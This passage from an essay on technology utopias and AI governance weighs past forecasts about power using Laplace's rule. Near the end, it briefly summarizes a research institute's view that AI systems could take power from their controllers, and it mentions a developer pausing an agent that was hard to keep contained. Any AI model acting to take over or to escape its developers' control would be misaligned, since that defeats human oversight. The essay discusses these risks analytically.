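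These forecasts are mainly about outcomes and have years left to run. Amodei and Altman treat power differently. Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace" in the way he expected it to advance health. He thought democracies would have to work for that result, partly by staying ahead in AI. Altman wrote that people could have almost anything with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", so his forecast about power is limited to a condition in parentheses. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine" but adds that it is not guaranteed.

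Web 2.0 is the closest past case, since the companies that ran the catalogs gained more from the long tail than most musicians did. Medicine is different because one patient's cure takes nothing from another's, whereas musicians compete for a limited number of listening hours. Drugs also become cheap once their patents expire. The health gains Amodei forecasts therefore have a better chance of reaching everyone than gains in wages or company profits.

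Past advocates' forecasts about outcomes also did somewhat better than their forecasts about power. The five testable outcome forecasts average 0.5 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.28 for the power forecasts.

### What the record is worth in numbers

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* independent cases, the estimated chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any cases are observed. After six failures and no successes, the estimate is the integral of p(1 − p)⁶ divided by the integral of (1 − p)⁶, both from 0 to 1, or 1/56 ÷ 1/7, which is 1/8.

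If we count the three voting schemes as one program and group the uprisings with Web 2.0, because they used the same platforms, there are six cases. None of the six made a forecast about power that fully held, so by Laplace's rule of succession the next program has a one in eight chance of making one that does. These figures are only an illustration, since they depend on debatable choices about what to count.

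The six cases were not really independent, though. Benkler built his theory on free software, and Barlow debated with Raymond. If Cybersyn, the internet movement and volunteer production count as three cases, the chance of success is one in five. Three failures are weaker evidence than six, so the estimate is closer to the one half that the rule gives with no evidence.

| Past cases counted | Successes | Cases | Chance for the next |
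|---|---|---|---|
| Six programs, power forecast fully held | 0 | 6 | 1 in 8 |
| The same programs as three groups | 0 | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Six programs, "held in part" also counts | 3 | 6 | 1 in 2 |
| Work that dissenters can copy and leave with, "held in part" also counts | 3 | 3 | 4 in 5 |
| Votes that one organization can cancel, "held in part" also counts | 0 | 2 | 1 in 4 |

The estimates depend more on the reference class, the set of past cases used, than on the arithmetic. Open-weight models belong with free software, which would give them a four-in-five chance of partial success, although a forked model ages faster than a forked program. Public-input projects and voluntary limits belong with ICANN and Facebook, which would give them a one-in-four chance. The rule would have given the same one in four for any two failures.

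Another option is to leave out the internet and use cases from *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay reviewing three books on technology and power. One of the books, by Waqar Zaidi, describes how British and American campaigners tried to put military aviation and then atomic energy under international control. Both attempts failed, which gives an estimated chance of success of one in four. Verity Harding, a former policy chief at Google DeepMind, prefers two successes, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and Britain's rules on embryo research, which banned experiments on embryos older than fourteen days. Adding them makes two successes in four cases and raises the estimate to one in two. Harding was looking for examples of well-governed technology, so this larger set leans towards optimism.

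An estimate like this is only a starting point. Suppose a developer lets inspectors publish freely, and that developers whose limits will last are three times as likely to do this as those whose limits won't. A one-in-eight chance that the limits will last then rises to 30 percent (odds of 1 to 7 become 3 to 7), and a one-in-five chance rises to about 43 percent. So strong evidence about a particular proposal can outweigh a record this short.

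### Is AI different?

The most common objection to using the record at all is that AI is unlike the technologies in it. This is at least partly true in three respects.

AI needs concentrated computing power, whereas anyone with a modem could publish online. Governments can therefore regulate AI through a few chip makers and large data centers, which helps those who want limits and hurts those who hope open weights will spread power. But this advantage for regulators may shrink. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI mostly assume that progress comes from pretraining ever larger models, and that developers were turning to other methods. Pretraining has continued to improve since then, but the worry about the laws still applies. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan writes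 that Anthropic used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

States are also involved early. The EU gained its power to inspect models less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, while Barlow was writing about an internet that had few laws of its own. But early involvement is not new. Chile's government ran Cybersyn from the start, and Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, made "the state matters" the first of five lessons from that history. Governments controlled atomic energy from the beginning but could not agree to share control of it. After the Second World War, the UN Charter obliged countries to agree "as soon as possible" on the forces they would make available to the Security Council, and they never did. The Manchester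 Compact could also remain unfinished if it leaves the details for later. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that companies now have more of the expertise than states do. Of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University counted in 2022, all but three came from industry.

The objection is strongest for systems that act for themselves. In every past case power went to people, such as officials, company owners or soldiers, but some researchers fear that it could go to the machines. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* summarizes the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The institute expects those who control such systems to hold power only briefly before the systems themselves take over. The record contains no evidence for or against this, so the failure of earlier utopias is no reason to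 dismiss it. OpenAI's September pause shows that keeping an AI agent where its developers want it is already a practical problem.

AI agents could also help users govern DAOs by reading every proposal and voting as their owners would, which might solve the problem of low turnout. But if most people used agents from the same few companies, those companies could end up controlling most of the votes. Something similar happened at Curve, where many token holders gave their votes to Convex because it was convenient, and Convex ended up with most of them.

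### Utopias as goals

Some defenders of utopias accept that the forecasts fail but say that accuracy is not the point. *Other worlds*, by Luke Munn and Liam Magee, aims to show the "inspirability" of Cybersyn, its power to make people imagine a different economy. This defense has some force. People have to picture a new institution before they can build it, and Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy explains how a hopeful picture can help bring about its own success.

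Munn and Magee trained a small open-weight model on interviews with Allende and another on Beer's writings, then had a third play Cybersyn and write plans for Chile from 1973 to 2023. The early plans included higher minimum wages and decentralized decisions. Later ones had "startup companies and innovation hubs" and a "national e-commerce platform", and no longer included the decentralized units of production. The plans drifted this way every time they ran the experiment. Munn and Magee suspect that the models' training data contained far more orthodox economics than socialist economics. If so, AI may mostly reproduce present arrangements when people ask it to imagine alternatives.

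A vision of the future can also do harm when governments adopt it as a goal. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, including one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem. They argue that such texts influence governments whether or not their predictions come true, because a future that looks inevitable makes other policies seem pointless. They cite a study of government plans in four countries that found a similar problem, in which money already spent on a promise became a reason to keep pursuing it. Julie Cohen also argued that confidence in early internet users' ability to protect themselves helped prevent regulation.

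Stallman and Barlow both described a freedom that most people did not get. Barlow's Declaration gave users nothing to enforce, but Stallman also wrote a license that programmers could take to court. Among the current visions, open weights come closest to Stallman's, because a developer can't recall a model once others have copies. Altman and Brockman's proposal is more like Barlow's until it names a first limit and someone outside the companies who can enforce it.
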